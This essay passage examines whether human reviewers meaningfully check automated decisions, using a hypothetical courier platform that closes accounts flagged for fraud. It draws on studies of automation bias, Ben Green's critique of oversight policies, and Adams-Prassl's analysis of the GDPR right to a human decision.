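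The way software presents a case can change which mistakes reviewers make. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared software that leads with a recommendation with software built around hypotheses for the user to test. Both groups performed equally well, but recommendations led people to require less evidence, which changed the mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Suppose two dispatchers each get 20 of 100 flags wrong. Anna closes 10 honest accounts and clears 10 cheats, while Ben closes 18 honest accounts and clears 2 cheats. A manager who only counts errors will rate them equally, even though Ben closes almost twice as many honest couriers' accounts.

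Some reviewers instead ignore good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants, and paid them according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others got advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

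Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and the discriminatory one still biased their choices against women and Italians.

Wilson's participants copied the advice and Gaudeul's often resisted it, but neither group filtered out the bias. Deference varies considerably between tasks and people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found that people followed incorrect advice at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants making pretrial decisions anchored on a risk score,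 which in some conditions widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

A platform can't learn from these experiments how many false flags its own dispatchers will catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial tasks. But a platform could measure whether its dispatchers catch closer to 70% or 5% of false flags by slipping cases with known answers into their queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fictional weapons.

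### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers have made much the same mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists the three approaches they take: restricting solely automated decisions, emphasising human discretion, and requiring meaningful human input. Article 22 of the GDPR takes the first approach. Wisconsin's cautions to judges about risk scores resemble the second, and the British test of "meaningful human involvement" the third.

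Green's argument goes roughly like this:

1. These policies let a government use a doubtful algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do the overseeing that the policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

He wants institutions to do the work that current policies leave to individual reviewers, but he doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers and keep the algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It would then have to let the public review the justification and get democratic approval before going ahead.

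If Green's proposal were applied to the platform, the company would have to demonstrate the 70%, perhaps to a regulator, since the public doesn't ordinarily approve a private company's software. This seems reasonable to ask of a company that wants credit for human review.

A defender of automation could object that dispatchers never had to pass such a test before they worked with software. If they closed accounts on a hunch and got half of them wrong, a demanding test for the new process would keep a worse one in place. Testing both processes would answer this objection. Green's argument also depends on the second step, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that reviewers often fail under the conditions they commonly get. A dispatcher with 20 minutes, the courier's phone number and no recommendation on her screen might still do well.

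### When the reviewer merely takes the blame

Suppose the platform gives one dispatcher an eight-hour day to review all 288 files, or 100 seconds each, and she approves 278 closures. Her screen shows the score and the route, but gives her no way to contact the courier. If she clears somebody who goes on cheating, her name is on the file, but if she closes an honest courier's account, her manager will probably never hear of it.

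When the courier who rode around the closed bridge complains, the platform can say that a human made the decision, and the managers who chose the software, the threshold and the 100 seconds go unnoticed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a position like the dispatcher's a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* explains that workers in this position absorb the responsibility for a system's failures.

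A reviewer merely takes the blame if she lacks the information, time or authority to reach a different result, or if disagreeing is worse for her than agreeing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, similarly distinguish a reviewer's formal position from what she needs to use it. A company can fix these problems, but only by spending money or giving up some control.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021), Austin Clyde, then at the University of Chicago, doubted that companies would employ enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own, because a company that did would have no need for automation. But the platform's software clears 9,712 couriers on its own and leaves 288 for the dispatcher, so it would save a lot of work even if she spent an hour on each. Clyde's argument is stronger for an employer that rejects 99,000 of 100,000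 applicants, because carefully reviewing every refusal would take nearly as long as reading all the applications.

Even a conscientious reviewer may miss something that the person affected knows. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises work on oversight for focusing on the person operating the system rather than on whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. The dispatcher could study the route for 20 minutes and still not learn about the bridge, which the courier could tell her about in a one-minute phone call.

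### Has the right to a human decision failed?

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl examines the aims of the right in Article 22, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them.

EU lawmakers wanted to protect people's ability to influence decisions and to stop decision-makers from abdicating responsibility. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) argues that research on human involvement doesn't support a general ban on automated decisions as a way to do this, and that a human can sometimes make things worse. A single rule for lending, health care, public services and work will also tend to be too vague to apply consistently or too detailed to fit every case. National courts and regulators disagree even about which decisions are solely automated, and he thinks the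 SCHUFA judgment added to the confusion.

He would have the law protect human agency by involving people at other points, which he calls before, after and above the loop:

- Before the loop, the company consults workers' representatives about buying, configuring and changing the software. Couriers could point out that police sometimes close bridges, and the platform could add road closures to its data before the software accuses anyone.
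- After the loop, a worker can get a written explanation, discuss the facts with a competent person, have a human review the decision and have the company correct it if the facts or reasons were wrong.
- Above the loop, the company assesses every year how its systems affect working conditions. If an assessor investigated 50 of the 288 closures, she could expect to find about 34 mistakes, a pattern that no single courier could see.

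In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl (2026) still wants a human in the loop for one decision, dismissal, which he would ban employers from automating in all circumstances. He would also stop them from using consent as a legal basis for managing people by algorithm.

The right to a human decision has failed, but Adams-Prassl and his colleagues explained in 2023 that requiring one only for dismissals makes careful review more realistic. If dispatchers had to review every order a platform allocated and every payment it adjusted, they would soon approve everything. Dismissals are rarer and unusually harmful, and the law already has to identify when they happen, for instance to work out final pay.

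A ban that covers only automated dismissal could still let software suspend people, as Uber and Foodinho did. The Platform Work Directive covers both dismissal and suspension, so it protects couriers better on this point.

Adams-Prassl's conclusion is also about a legal right and doesn't settle whether people have a moral claim to a human decision. If companies satisfy Article 22 by having people rubber-stamp automated decisions, the law has failed to protect dignity. Someone who thinks the defendant in Grant and colleagues' example deserved real jurors could agree with all of this without changing their mind.

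### Changing the process in other ways

Automating approvals but leaving refusals to a human reviewer prevents many of the mistakes that hurt people, provided the reviewer is careful. It works less well when people compete. If software chooses 50 applicants for 50 jobs, it has in effect refused everyone else.

Keeping the account open until the courier has had a hearing answers the complaint that nobody heard her side. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice required a similar check for state surveillance. It held that automated analysis of people's phone and location data always involves some error, so a person must re-examine any match before the authorities act against someone. This guarantees human review, but not a chance to reply. Waiting for a hearing lets cheats carry on for a few days, but a platform can reduce the loss by withholding payment for the disputed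 trips in the meantime.

A hearing leaves open what happens if the courier never replies. If the platform may then close her account, a courier who was on holiday loses her work, much as people in Michigan were penalised for missing a questionnaire. Requiring the company to prove its case protects her even if she says nothing, whereas Robodebt required welfare recipients to disprove their debts.

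It would also force the company to think about how much a flag proves. Only 90 of the 288 flagged couriers are cheats, so a flag alone means a 31% chance of fraud, well below "more likely than not". The company would need other evidence, such as a customer's statement or a repeated pattern. If 1,000 of the 10,000 couriers were cheats and the software's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 900 cheats and 180 honest people, and a flag would mean an 83% chance of fraud. But most of the increase would come from the behaviour of other couriers, so anyone who thinks an accusation needs evidence about the accused would still want more.

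An independent appeal addresses the complaint that nobody is accountable for the decision, because someone outside the company can demand the reasons for it and overrule it. Independence matters because the platform loses little when it wrongly closes an account. But if only 20% of the honest couriers whose accounts were closed appealed, even a tribunal that never made a mistake would leave 158 of them without accounts. If the platform had to send every closure to the tribunal automatically, that number would no longer depend on who had the confidence to complain.

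Simpler models mainly help with the complaint that rules are arbitrary. If the company can see that the model uses the make of a courier's phone, it can ask why and remove it. Seeing how a model works doesn't reliably help reviewers, though. It made participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment experiment worse at correcting large mistakes. The benefit comes from fixing the model before anyone uses it. If engineers cut the share of honest couriers it flags from 2% to 0.5%, about 50 would lose their accounts without any review, compared with 59 with the careful reviewer. But simplicity alone doesn't guarantee such an improvement.

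Not automating the decision at all does the most to answer the complaint that the company treats people as data points. It answers the complaint about power only if the company also stops the tracking. The company would then have to look for fraud by following up complaints from customers, some of whom are mistaken or prejudiced. It would probably catch fewer cheats, and it might accuse either more or fewer honest people.

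### When software still does better alone

A reviewer is useful only if she clears a larger share of honest couriers than of cheats. Suppose she clears 30% of both. She saves 59 honest couriers and lets 27 cheats go, but the platform could get the same result by clearing 30% of flagged couriers at random. Raising the software's threshold would probably work better, because it would drop the weakest flags.

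So software alone tends to do better when the reviewer has no extra information. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment saw the same facts about each applicant that the AI used, and overriding it cost most of them money. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, likewise report that human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

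In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow an AI's advice less when it would help them most. He recommends that decision-makers who know this about themselves commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

The closed bridge case differs because the software lacks the fact that decides it. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema almost every week. A formula will predict that he goes this week too, but anybody who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, people who may override a formula tend to find too many such exceptions. A platform could address both problems by letting a dispatcher stop a closure only if she records a specific fact that the software didn't have. This rule wouldn't suit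 decisions about what is fair, because reviewers can disagree with the software about fairness without knowing any extra facts.

Software is also a good choice when a mistake is easy to reverse. A bank that blocks a suspicious card payment can text the customer, who confirms it and pays a minute later without involving bank staff. A delivery app could similarly ask a courier why she took the long route and check her answer against the police's list of closed roads. This would catch the mistake about the bridge sooner than most human reviewers could, though it wouldn't satisfy a courier who wanted a person to listen.

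Many people do seem to want a human reviewer. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which job seekers chose between hiring procedures. They were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose a procedure if a human made the final decision than if AI decided alone. An appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit each had a smaller effect. Those three effects stayed about the same when the software made more mistakes, which suggests that people don't want these features only to correct errors. But the job seekers saw only descriptions of the procedures, so they couldn't tell whether the human would read their application or approve the software's choice in a few seconds.
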